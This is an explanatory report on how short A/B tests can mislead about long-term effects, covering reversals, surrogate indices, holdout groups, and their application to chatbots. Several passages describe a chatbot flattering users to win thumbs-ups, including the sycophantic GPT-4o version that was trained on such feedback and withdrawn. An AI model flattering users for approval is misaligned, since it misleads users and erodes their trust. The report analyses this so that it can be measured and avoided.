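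Google built the predictions into the criterion it used to judge changes to its ads. In 2011 it also changed the auction that decides which ads appear, to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. Users' learning had a strong effect on smartphones, and over two years Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50%. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business. They don't quantify either benefit, but a company is unlikely to halve the number of ads it shows without good evidence that it can afford to.

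LinkedIn used a similar design and found no such reversal. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) gave groups of about a million members a fixed spacing between ads. They compared each group with members from a pool of about 50 million who saw that spacing only 0.42% of the time. After three months, the learned effects on clicks and revenue were much smaller than the immediate effects, so showing more ads still brought in more money. But most of the learned effects were still growing, especially among members who seldom visited.

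### Three reversals

In some published tests, an early loss became a gain, or the reverse. In others, the effect grew or shrank but kept its sign.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Visits fall | Visits are higher after a year |
| YouTube demotes sensational videos | Watch time is down 0.5% at three weeks | Watch time is up at three months |
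| Bing shows worse search results | Sessions per user rise for three days | Sessions per user fall |
| Pandora plays more ads | Listening falls | Listening falls much further |
| YouTube recommends more varied videos | More people watch each day | The gain grows over four months |
| Pinterest adds notification badges | Daily users rise by 7% | The gain shrinks to 2.5% |

Facebook tested sending people only the few notifications that a model predicted they would rate highly. According to the company's account, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the team kept the test running for a year because it suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more. Visits fell at first, then gradually recovered and finally exceeded those of the control group. If the team had judged the change after a few weeks, it would have had good reason to reject it.

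When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", people watched less at first, presumably because they had been clicking on the sensational videos. By three months, they were watching more than a holdout group that still had the old ranking. This account comes from Cristos Goodrow, who led search and recommendations at YouTube. It appears in a 2017 business book, which *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites. The published account does not give the size of the later gain or a margin of error for either result.

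The Bing experiment is the best documented of the three. In early 2011, Microsoft gave half of 2.2 million users an older, less accurate ranking of search results for 47 days. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) reports that sessions per user rose for three days and then gradually fell, though the researchers had expected an immediate drop. The decline took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Distinct queries per session rose by more than 2% on the first day because people had to search again.

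Many users noticed little, since the top three results often stayed the same. To study people who had clearly received worse results, Song and colleagues compared about 5,000 users who first encountered them after the third week with similar users in the control group. The affected users searched more for about a week, then less. Their daily sessions fell by 5% within days and by as much as 20% later. The share of simple queries, such as typing "facebook" to reach Facebook's website, rose by about a quarter, apparently because they still trusted Bing to find a familiar site but no longer trusted it to answer a difficult question.

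However, the early rise in sessions per user was not statistically significant, so a careful company would not have called it a win. The increase in queries was significant, but Bing later learned to treat extra queries per session as a sign of trouble. A better metric, the share of searches that led to a click and at least 30 seconds on the chosen page, fell immediately. The reversal is therefore partly a warning about poorly chosen metrics, since a short test judged by that share would have caught the problem.

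### How effects grew at Pandora

For 21 months between 2014 and 2016, the internet radio service Pandora varied how many ads its listeners heard. Goli, Huang and colleagues analyzed data on almost 35 million people in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024). Nine groups were scheduled to have three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break, for a total of 3 to 12 ads an hour. The actual range was narrower, partly because Pandora often had no suitable ad to play, but the group with the most ads still heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest.

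People who heard more ads listened less, and the long-run response was three times as large as a month-long test would have shown. Even two months would have been too short, since Sigerson and colleagues note that the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with over seven million users. The effect on listening took more than a year to level off, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

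More ads reduced listening both early and late, but the size of the reduction can determine whether a change is worth making. Suppose extra ads raise revenue per hour of listening by 10%, while hours fall by 4% after a month and by 12% in the long run. Advertising revenue is then up 5.6% after a month (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056) but down 3.2% in the long run (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968). A company relying on the one-month result would launch a change that eventually loses revenue, even though the test correctly showed that people would listen less.

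Goli and colleagues also checked whether Pandora could have learned the same things without an experiment. They tried several standard methods of estimating the effects from ordinary usage records, and the results were often misleading. With some methods, more ads appeared to reduce paid subscriptions, when in fact more people paid to avoid the ads.

### Evidence that reversals are rare

Most of the practitioners at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe said that reversals, where the short-term and long-term effects point in opposite directions, were not a widespread concern. They agreed that public reports exaggerate how often reversals happen, because reversals make better stories. Researchers at Google have likewise found that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction.

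The evidence from Microsoft seems even stronger. Sigerson and colleagues quote Kohavi and colleagues, who looked for a Microsoft experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. They found none. The Bing experiment with deliberately worse search results doesn't contradict this, because the early rise in sessions wasn't statistically significant.

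Netflix has published the largest systematic comparison. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 1,098 new versions from 200 tests of its personalization algorithms. They used a formula to predict each version's 63-day effect from the first 14 days of data, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. The predicted and measured effects led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time.

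That figure overstates how informative the short tests were. About 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant, so labeling every version "not significant" would have matched 79% of them without using any data. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The 14-day method found no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases, 7.5 points more than the two-month results, so the two must disagree in at least 7.5% of cases.

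Of the versions the 14-day method would have launched, 79% were also significant winners at two months. The method found 65% of the two-month winners. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed winners by running about 53% more tests, which would be possible because each would take two weeks instead of nine. Most importantly for the third premise, the method would not have launched any version that proved significantly harmful at two months.

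Social networks offer further evidence that ranking by short-term measures can lead to lasting gains in use. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by how likely a user is to click, comment or react. At the 2024 workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms reported experiments that gave some users a mostly chronological feed instead. Those users spent much less time on the platform and came back less often, and the difference lasted for months or years. However, the standard feeds also included measures of quality, which may explain part of the difference.

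### How much the agreement proves

These findings are good evidence that a platform that launches the winner of a short test will usually still have the gain a few months later. They are much weaker evidence that users benefit, because in nearly every case the later outcome was another measure of use or revenue. For example, people with the standard feed spent more time on the platform than people with a chronological one, but that doesn't show they were glad to have spent it.

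Nine weeks is also short compared with the year Pandora's effects took to develop. Netflix's two-month outcome was an average over all 63 days, including the first 14. If a change raised viewing by 1% for 14 days and then lowered it by 0.2% for the remaining 49, the average would still be slightly positive.

Microsoft's search for reversals could have missed many real ones, because it counted a reversal only when the early and later effects were both statistically significant. If a test has a 30% chance of detecting each effect and the errors are independent, it will detect both about 9% of the time. In practice, it will detect reversals even less often, because the early and later results come largely from the same users, and chance errors tend to push both results in the same direction.

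Tests that companies let run for months aren't typical either. Sigerson and colleagues say that teams usually end a test early if its effect is very good or very bad, and are especially quick to stop one that is clearly harmful. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a test in which Microsoft changed a button on its MSN home page to open the Mail app instead of Outlook.com. Clicks rose because confused users kept trying the button, but the gain shrank every day. Microsoft stopped the test midway to avoid annoying people, so nobody knows whether the gain would have turned into a loss.

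Early stopping is most likely to hide effects that start out bad and later turn good. When a change reduces visits in its first month, a company will rarely give it eleven more months to recover, as Facebook did in its notification test. Reversals are probably less common than published cases suggest, as the workshop's participants believed, but more common than companies' own records show. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

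### Why reversals cluster in content quality

The workshop's participants named three kinds of change in which reversals are more likely. One was aggressive selling in games, which brings in money at first but drives players away. Another was certain pricing tests, such as Airbnb's, where the best price for a night depends on how far ahead a guest books, so a short test can mislead. The third was changes to the quality or relevance of content. This group includes YouTube's demotion of sensational videos, Bing's worse results, and an experiment in which Facebook withheld quality filters from some users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

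Cunningham and colleagues offer a reason. Many of the specialists at their workshop had found that lower-quality posts attract more engagement, particularly on politics and health. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterward that they don't like them. Users click on a post because it appeals to them, but they decide whether to come back based on their experience of many posts, and it can take weeks of disappointing ones to change that decision.

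Experienced testers can be right that reversals are rare overall even if they are common among changes to quality. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests, of which 900 concern things like layout and loading speed and 100 concern the quality of content. If 1 of the 900 and 10 of the 100 reverse, the overall rate is only 1.1%, but the short-term result is wrong in 10% of the quality tests.

A chatbot's value lies mostly in the quality of its answers, which almost any change to its model or system prompt affects. Short-term and long-term effects may therefore point in opposite directions more often at an AI company than the overall rate at a social network or streaming service suggests. But many changes to a model make its answers more accurate, and users who can check those answers should like them both immediately and later. The risk of a reversal is greatest for changes to tone, agreement and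 confidence, which can make an answer more attractive without making it better.

### Whether the findings apply to chatbots

Little public evidence compares the short-term and long-term effects of a change to a chatbot. In Chai's 30-day test, three reward models increased both conversation length and retention, so the short-term and long-term effects went in the same direction. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people initially found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, and that lead shrank but did not reverse. OpenAI withdrew HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, within days, so it is unknown whether the reported increase in users returning daily would have lasted.

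The reversals at search engines and social networks happened because users eventually noticed that something was wrong or tiresome. Searchers saw that Bing's results didn't answer their questions, and Facebook users could tell when a notification wasn't worth opening. Chatbot users can also notice broken code or a rambling answer. But they may never notice that praise was undeserved, so even a year-long test of retention could miss the harm such praise does.

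Users may also lose trust in a chatbot without leaving it. In the Bing experiment, users who got worse results searched on only 0.3% fewer days overall, but the most clearly affected ones switched to easier queries. Someone who has caught a chatbot making things up might likewise stop asking it about contracts but keep using it for birthday messages. The number of visits would stay the same, but the company could detect the loss of trust by tracking how difficult or important people's questions are.

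Google's post-period could help AI companies separate such learning from the immediate appeal of a new version. After three months with either a warmer or a plainer model, both groups would receive the same model, and the company would compare how often they returned, what they asked and whether they checked its claims. Frequent model releases make this easier in one respect, because replacing both versions with the same successor creates a post-period if the test has run long enough for users to learn something and the company has recorded who was in each group.

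## Surrogate metrics for long-term outcomes

A company that replaces its model every few months can't wait a year for the result of each test. It can try to predict a change's long-term effect with a *surrogate metric*, a short-term measure, or a formula combining several, used in place of the long-term outcome.

A measure can correlate with a long-term outcome and still be a bad surrogate, because a surrogate has to predict how a change to the product will affect that outcome. Suppose 60% of chatbot users who upload a profile picture still use the chatbot after 90 days, compared with 30% of those who don't. Uploading a picture predicts who will stay, probably because keen users are more likely to bother. But if the company gives every account a picture automatically, retention won't rise.

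### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out what has become the standard method. A company first uses past records, which need not come from an experiment, to fit a formula that predicts users' long-term outcomes from their short-term measures. It then applies the formula to every user in a new randomized test, where only the short-term measures are available so far, and compares the average prediction in the two groups.

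For example, past records might show that each extra day of use in the first two weeks is associated with 90-day retention that is 3 percentage points higher, and each extra type of task with retention that is 2 points higher. If a new version raises the averages by 0.2 days and 0.1 types of task, the predicted effect is 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 points. The weights come from past data, so managers don't have to argue about which metric matters more.

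In symbols, let *Y* be the long-term outcome, *S* the surrogates, *X* what the company knew about the user before the test, and *W* the version, with 1 for new and 0 for old. The index is the expected outcome in the past records for a user with given values of *S* and *X*:

*μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

In a randomized test, the predicted effect is E[*μ*(*S*, *X*) | *W* = 1] − E[*μ*(*S*, *X*) | *W* = 0].

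### What the index assumes

The prediction equals the true effect if three assumptions hold. In the formulas below, ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "given".

- **Unconfoundedness:** *W* ⊥ (*S*(0), *S*(1), *Y*(0), *Y*(1)) | *X*, where *S*(1) and *Y*(1) are the user's results with the new version and *S*(0) and *Y*(0) those with the old one. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy:** *W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*. If two users have the same background and the same surrogates, knowing which version each one had must not help predict who will stay.
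- **Comparability:** *P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*, where *P* marks whether a user comes from the past records or the new test. The past relation between surrogates and outcome must still hold.

Surrogacy fails if the change affects the outcome by a route that the surrogates don't measure. It can also fail if something unmeasured affects both the surrogates and the outcome, even when the change affects the outcome only through the surrogates. In *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) give free time as a common example at subscription services, because people with more free time use the service more and are also more likely to stay.

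Suppose each free evening adds one day to a person's first-week use, and later use equals first-week use plus one day for each free evening. In past records, people with one more day of early use have two more days of later use. If a new version adds a day to everyone's first week, a surrogate index based on those records will predict two more days of later use. The version will add only one, because it gives nobody a free evening. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index for cases like this, where an unmeasured cause affects both early and later use.

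Athey and colleagues prove that the two sets of data can't be used to test the assumptions, because the past records don't include who received the new version and the new test data don't include who stayed. To check the method, they used a California job-training experiment with nine years of results from four places. They hid the long-term results for Riverside, built the index with data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and predicted the effect on employment in Riverside. They needed only the first six quarters of data to predict an effect close to the true nine-year one.

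The prediction's standard error was also 35% smaller than the direct estimate's, because the prediction left out later fluctuations in employment unrelated to the training. But the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results. They suggest building a library that records which surrogates have worked for which kinds of program.

The index has also worked in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing customers by their raw revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

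### The surrogate paradox

A change can improve a surrogate and still worsen the outcome, even when the two are positively correlated. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose a company estimates from past data that each additional point of thumbs-up share adds 0.3 points of 90-day retention. An update that makes its chatbot more flattering raises the thumbs-up share by 5 points, so the predicted gain in retention is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points. But the flattery also lowers retention by 2 points because some users stop trusting the chatbot. The true effect is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 points. If the company relies on the prediction, it will launch an update that reduces retention.

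The index is wrong by 2 points, exactly the effect it misses. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the error always equals the missed effect in a linear model if the company knows the surrogate's own effect correctly. Testing more users would only make the company more confident in the wrong prediction.

More surrogates can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index that predicts purchases from clicks on informative advertisements. The index overestimates sales from a clickbait advertisement, because many people who click on it don't want the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website reduces the error, because people who were tricked into clicking tend to leave soon. The chatbot company could count how often users ask for sources or question an answer, but this would detect the loss of trust only if the loss began during the test.

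Bibaut and colleagues describe how the paradox can also arise when a change affects some users differently from others. Suppose 80% of subscribers will stay whatever happens. A change makes them use the service for one more hour a week, but makes the other 20% use it for half an hour less and lowers their retention by 3 points. Average use rises by 0.7 hours a week (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5), while overall retention falls by 0.6 points (0.2 × 3). An index that accounted for each subscriber's earlier risk of leaving could detect this if the company had a good measure of that risk.

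### Errors too small to detect and large enough to matter

In many tests, the users who joined first reach the long-term date while the company is still waiting for the rest. The company can use their outcomes to check the surrogate index, but Chen found that this check often misses serious errors. Chen simulated tests in which a known share of the effect bypassed the surrogate and 20% of users had known outcomes. With 10,000 users, the index's 95% confidence intervals became unreliable once about 9% of the effect bypassed the surrogate, but the check usually missed the problem until the share reached 37%. With 100,000 users, the intervals became unreliable at 3%, and the check usually missed the problem until 16%. The check can detect smaller shares in a larger test, but smaller shares also make the intervals unreliable because the intervals are narrower.

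The same problem appeared in real data. In an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the index's estimate was off by 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the correct value only 7.2% of the time. The check flagged a problem in 11% of trials, but it did detect a violation in an advertising experiment with 14 million users.

Chen recommends a method called PPI++, which uses the early users' outcomes to correct the prediction. In its simplest form, the estimate is

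predicted effect for all users + (measured effect for early users − predicted effect for early users).

If the index predicts a gain of 1.4 points for all users and 1.5 for the early users, but their retention fell by 0.5, the corrected estimate is 1.4 + (−0.5 − 1.5) = −0.6 points. PPI++ also adjusts the weight on the predictions according to how informative they are.

The correction makes estimates less precise. When surrogacy held and 5 to 20% of outcomes were known, the surrogate index's typical error was about 3 to 5.5 times smaller than that of an estimate from those outcomes alone, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 times smaller for PPI++. PPI++ can also give misleading estimates if early users differ from later ones, or if the outcome is so rare that few early users experience it. And it can't correct a two-week test of 90-day retention, because nobody in the test has reached day 90.

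### Learning from past experiments

The specialists Sigerson and colleagues consulted preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary usage records. Each long experiment provides estimates of its effects on the surrogate and the long-term outcome. A line fitted to these pairs of effects from many experiments shows how the outcome tends to change when the company changes the surrogate. Random assignment gives both groups in an experiment the same amount of free time on average, so free time doesn't distort the slope as it can in usage records.

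An index learned from ordinary records can still lead to good decisions. For example, an index that has one surrogate and doubles every predicted effect will still rank changes in the right order. Two organizations at the workshop reported that launch decisions based on such an index usually agreed with decisions based on the long-term outcome. The exaggeration matters more when a company weighs the predicted gain against a cost. The index's confidence intervals don't account for this bias, and they can be very narrow even when the surrogates explain little of the outcome.

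### Correlated measurement error

Past experiments can mislead too, because a company knows only the estimated effects. If the treatment group in one test happens to contain more enthusiasts, both its thumbs-up share and its retention will look better. Across many tests, this *correlated measurement error* makes the two estimated effects correlate even if no change had any effect. A company can detect the error by randomly reshuffling which users count as treated in each past test. The true effects are then zero, but the estimated effects are still correlated.

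Let *V* be the variance of the true effects on the surrogate across tests, and *N* the variance that chance adds to the estimates. If *β* is the true slope between effects, and *b* is the slope between surrogate and outcome among ordinary users, the fitted slope will tend toward

(*βV* + *bN*)/(*V* + *N*).

Suppose the changes a company has tested raised thumbs-ups mainly through flattery, so that each extra point of thumbs-ups lowered retention by 0.1 points. Among ordinary users, each extra point of thumbs-ups is associated with 0.3 points more retention. If *V* and *N* are equal, the fitted slope is (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = +0.1, and the company would wrongly conclude that flattery helps retention.

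*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding more tests of the same size doesn't solve the problem. The extra tests leave *V* and *N* unchanged, so the fitted slope converges to the wrong value. Larger tests help because doubling the number of users in each test halves *N*.

Another solution is for the company to randomly split the users in each past test into halves A and B, each containing treated and control users. It then compares the effect on thumbs-ups in half A with the effect on retention in half B. Enthusiasts who happen to land in half A's treatment group can't affect the estimate from half B, so the covariance between the two estimates across tests reflects only the true effects.

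An ordinary regression of one half on the other would still give a slope too close to zero, because chance adds variance to the thumbs-up estimates. Each half has half the users, so its noise variance is 2*N*, and the slope in the example would be −0.1/3, or about −0.03. Instead of dividing by the variance of these estimates, the company divides by the covariance between the thumbs-up effects in the two halves. This covariance is *V* on average, so the slope is −0.1, the true value. The jackknife method that Bibaut and colleagues developed at Netflix uses the same principle but leaves out one user at a time, so it wastes less data.

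The correction makes little difference when tests are very large. In the 15 Netflix tests that Chou studied, the effects on clicks varied about 12 times as much as their standard errors, and the slopes with and without splitting were nearly the same.

### Why the short-term version of the outcome is hard to beat

A company can skip the formula and use the short-term version of the outcome itself, such as daily use over two weeks to predict daily use over six months. Sigerson and colleagues call this an *autosurrogate* and report broad agreement that it is hard to outperform. One reason is that if the long-term outcome is an average over every day, it already includes the first two weeks. An autosurrogate also captures any effect on the outcome that appears early, even if no one has measured the cause.

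Another reason is that companies usually need to know only whether to launch, so the autosurrogate can understate an effect by half and still lead to the right decision. In Netflix's 200 tests, this simple approach agreed with the long-term result so often that a complicated formula could add little. Managers also want to know why a metric moved, and they distrust an index that nobody can explain.

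Some outcomes have no useful short-term version. A one-week test can't measure how many people will still be active a month later, and few people book two holidays during a test, so it can't measure repeat bookings well. A company can also raise short-term revenue in ways that irritate customers, who later leave. In the flattery example, second-week retention would be a better guide than thumbs-ups because it would reflect any early loss of trust. It would still mislead if most users took a month to become disillusioned.

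### Blending a fast proxy with a slow metric

A company may be able to measure the outcome it cares about during a test, but too imprecisely to rely on. Chou proposes combining it with a faster proxy:

blended effect = *a* × effect on proxy + (1 − *a*) × effect on main metric.

The best weight *a* depends on the size of the test. With several metrics, the weights are approximately proportional to

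(*Σ* + (1 + *z*²) 2*Ω*/*n*)⁻¹ *Γ*,

where *Σ* describes how the true effects vary together across past tests, *Ω* is the noise from individual users, *n* is the number of users per group, and *Γ* describes how the effects on each metric vary with those on the main one. The threshold for significance is *z*. As *n* grows, the noise term disappears and all the weight moves to the main metric. A stricter threshold increases the penalty on noisy metrics, which shifts weight toward the proxy.

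At Netflix, the proxy was clicks and the main metric was plays. For a typical test with 5 million users per group, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks. Below about 2 million users, the best blend used only clicks, and at 25 million it put about 90% of the weight on plays. Chou estimates that the blend would produce larger gains in plays than either metric alone at every test size in the data.

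An AI company could blend thumbs-ups with return visits in the same way. In large tests, the blend would give some protection against choosing a version that people like but don't come back to. It would not protect against harms that appear after the test, because neither metric would reflect them.

### A stock of past experiments

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, predict the effect of a new experiment directly from the effects of earlier ones, using 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. For each new experiment, their method finds past experiments whose effects followed a similar path from day 6 to day 19. It uses those experiments to fit a formula for the effect on day 55, then applies the formula to the new experiment.

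Data from DoorDash gave evidence that the usual assumptions failed there. If surrogacy and comparability hold and the relations are linear, the treatment effect should follow the same trend as the outcome. The two trends differed by far more than chance would explain. For example, orders might fall every January while the benefit of a better menu stays the same. Experiments also differed from one another. For about 77% of some 1,000 metrics, the 50 most similar experiments had a significantly different pattern from the rest.

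The researchers tested their method in chronological order, using earlier experiments to predict the next 50. It was more accurate than two simplified versions of the surrogate index. They couldn't compare it with the full index, which needs data on individual users. Their theory assumes that each experiment is large enough for chance differences between users to be negligible. If an experiment is too small, the test may overstate the method's accuracy, because the same enthusiastic users can raise both the early effects and the day-55 effect being predicted.

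### When teams aim at the surrogate

A surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once a team tries to raise it. One participant at the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a company whose past experiments show that use on day 7 predicts use on day 60. If a team sent everyone a notification every seven days, use on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict use on day 60, because people would be coming back in response to the notification rather than because they liked the product.

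A surrogate index can become misleading without anyone intending it. Suppose thumbs-ups rose in past tests mainly because answers became more accurate, and retention rose with them. If developers then train a model on thumbs-ups, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the model may get more of them by flattering users instead. The index will still predict the same gain in retention for each extra thumbs-up, even though that gain used to come from accuracy. The same error can occur when developers use the index to choose among finished versions.

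The company can discover the problem only by running some new tests until it knows the long-term outcome. It has to keep doing this because an index that worked for last year's changes may not work for this year's. The workshop's participants generally thought that an index works well only for the kind of change it was built from, so an index built from tests of notifications could give a very wrong estimate of a new ranking algorithm's long-term effect.

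### New products without past experiments

A new kind of product has no past experiments of its own. A company might learn from its chatbot that users who send more messages are more likely to stay, then launch an agent that completes whole tasks from a single request. Users send fewer messages because the agent is more useful, but a surrogate index built on the chatbot data predicts that they will leave.

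Less radical changes can also be a problem. If no past test moved thumbs-ups by more than one point, a company has to guess whether the relation still holds for a gain of five. Teams usually end tests with such large effects early, so few long tests include them. An index with ten surrogates also needs at least ten long experiments, and in practice many more, to estimate the weights without extra assumptions. Sigerson and colleagues report that many organizations have too few. They list new products among the cases where the short-term version of the outcome can also perform poorly. Companies then have to rely more on judgment, informed for example by interviews about how people use the product.

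Even with data from many experiments, researchers can only predict outcomes that someone has measured. The job-training researchers could predict employment because they had followed other trainees for nine years. To build an index of how much users learn, an AI company would first have to measure what some users had learned months later.

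## Long-term holdout groups

A company can check a predicted long-term effect by keeping a randomly chosen holdout group. Unlike an ordinary control group, which gets the new version at launch, a holdout group goes without it for months or years. The company can then release a change to nearly everyone after two weeks and still measure its effects over a year.

### Three designs

| Design | What the company withholds | What the company can learn |
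|---|---|---|
| Feature holdout | One feature, usually for several months | Whether that feature's early effect lasts |
| Team holdout | Everything a team launches in a period, such as six months | What all the launches achieved together |
| Permanent holdout | A whole class of changes, such as ads, indefinitely | What that class of changes does over years |

A feature holdout can reveal slow benefits as well as fading ones. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* (2022) describes a Facebook feature that invited people watching a video game stream to join the streamer's community. After four weeks, more people had joined communities, but the team's business metrics hadn't changed. The team believed that communities take time to grow, so it launched the feature and kept a small holdout. Four months later, the feature had raised the main metrics by a double-digit percentage. Statsig, which sells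 software for running holdouts, doesn't name the metrics.

A team holdout also measures the team's total effect, which the team can't find by adding up its A/B results. Statsig gives the example of ten features that each seem to raise a shopping app's revenue by 2% but together raise it by only 12%. One reason for such a gap is the winner's curse. Datadog, another vendor of testing software, points out that a holdout avoids this bias because the company estimates the combined effect once, instead of adding up results it selected for being significant.

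Features can also interact badly. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* says that the company's holdouts have exposed changes that each did well alone but did harm together over several months. For example, a chatbot company might test five kinds of reminder one at a time and find that each brings people back, but users who get all five might turn off notifications altogether.

At the start of each half-year, most product teams on Facebook's main app choose 1 to 5% of users and withhold new features from them, according to Statsig. After six months they compare this group with everyone else, give it the new features and draw a new group. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms use such comparisons to set goals for teams. A team then gets credit for gains that last for months, although the goal is often still a measure of use, such as daily active users.

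### Pinterest's notification badges

Pinterest's original A/B test of badges, the numbers that tell people they have notifications waiting, found that they raised daily active users by 7%. John Egan, an engineer at Pinterest, wondered whether people would become immune to badges, so his team kept a holdout group of 1% of users who didn't get them. CXL's *Hold-Out Groups*, an article on a marketing training site, reports that the gain shrank to 2.5% over a year, then rose to 4% after another change to the product. If 20% of the holdout group opened Pinterest on a given day, a 7% gain would mean that 21.4% of other users did, and a 2.5% gain would mean that 20.5% did.

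Pinterest was right to launch badges if it wanted more daily users, but the A/B test overstated the lasting gain almost threefold. An error of that size can mislead a team about what to build next. Egan told CXL that Pinterest also keeps holdouts, typically for three to six months, when a very large win might persuade a team to change its strategy.

Egan also found that badges turned some people who would have rarely or never visited into more regular users (quoted in *アプリアイコンにお知らせの数字バッジはつけよう*, a 2024 Japanese blog post), and concluded that badges improve long-term retention. However, these people were still getting badges when Pinterest measured their use, so the holdout shows that the reminders kept working, but not whether people came to like Pinterest more. Pinterest could have tested that by removing badges from everyone and checking whether the difference remained, as Google did with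 ads.

### Facebook's group with fewer quality rules

In one holdout, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer of its quality rules, which push down posts that it classifies as poor. The most important missing rules targeted clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, users in the group were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

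Anyone with only the first month's data would have concluded that the quality rules reduced activity. The public record doesn't show when the effect reversed, so even a six-month team holdout might have ended too soon.

This is one of the few documented sign reversals, but the evidence has gaps. The one-month result comes from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a 2023 book. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how large the later decline was. Facebook probably revised its quality rules during those two years. If so, the group was missing different rules at the end than at the beginning, and the revisions may explain some of the reversal.

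### Facebook's ad-free group

Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned a small share of new accounts to a group that sees almost no ads. In 2022 the group made up 0.5% of users, or about 14.5 million of 2.9 billion. Because Facebook assigns people when they sign up, the group's members have never gotten used to seeing ads in their feeds. Facebook uses the group to measure how ads affect use and to find bugs that ads cause.

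Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used the group to study how much people value Facebook. They asked 53,166 users in 13 countries, including 13,449 from the ad-free group, whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a specific amount of money. Each person received one offer, between $5 and $100 or the local equivalent. People had a reason to answer honestly because they knew the researchers might carry out their choice. Someone who wanted at least $60 would refuse $40, because if she accepted, she might have to give up Facebook for too little money.

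From the share of people who accepted each amount, the researchers estimated that the median user wanted $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from $3.06 less with ads to $1.25 more. Ads may therefore reduce the median value slightly or not at all, and are unlikely to reduce it by more than a tenth.

People who saw ads had also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. A company that judged by time spent would conclude that ads made the service noticeably worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may reduce time spent simply by drawing people to other websites, and they conclude that time spent is a poor guide to how ads affect users. The holdout allowed both comparisons, but only the survey measured how much people valued Facebook.

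The survey has its own weakness because it covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous 30 days. Suppose ten people value an ad-free service at $10, $20 and so on up to $100 a month, for a median of $55. Ads make the service worth $5 less to each person, and the two who value it least leave. The remaining eight have a median of $60, so ads appear to have raised the service's value even though they lowered it for everyone. A researcher could check for this by comparing how many people left each original group.

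Four of the paper's seven authors worked at Meta, and a fifth did so during the research. The study also compared almost no ads with the usual number, so it can't show what would happen if Facebook showed twice as many.

### Costs and flaws

Every withheld feature leaves the company with two versions of its software to maintain. If it withholds ten features from ten separate random groups, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and any of them could break. A team holdout reduces this to two versions, one with all the new features and one with none. But if the old version breaks and nobody notices, the company will be comparing its new features with a faulty product. Statsig recommends checking the holdout group about once a month.

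A holdout group also has to be large enough to detect the effect. The usual rule for an A/B test, 16*σ*²/*δ*² users per group, assumes two groups of equal size. A small holdout needs about half as many users, 8*σ*²/*δ*², because its comparison group is so large that it adds almost no noise. If half of the imagined chatbot's two million users return each week, withholding a feature from 20,000 users, or 1% of the total, gives the company an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. Detecting a change of 0.2 points would take a holdout of about a million users, half of the total, because the two groups would then be similar in size and the usual rule would apply.

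Large holdouts can be expensive. When Instagram began showing a few ads, it set aside a large ad-free group to detect small effects. As its advertising business grew, the group cost it more revenue. According to Statsig, shrinking the group took months and could have ruined Instagram's main way to measure the impact of ads.

Users in a holdout group may miss real improvements. Statsig advises companies not to withhold bug fixes, and to draw a new group each cycle so that the same users don't always miss improvements. But a company that replaces the group every six months can't observe an effect that takes two years to appear.

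Withholding protections raises a more serious objection. Meta also runs content holdouts, temporarily leaving up a small sample of posts that break its rules to measure the effect of removing such posts. It limits the delay to seven days and never delays action on severe violations, such as child exploitation. These limits reduce the harm, but seven days is too short to measure what years of weaker protection would do to a user.

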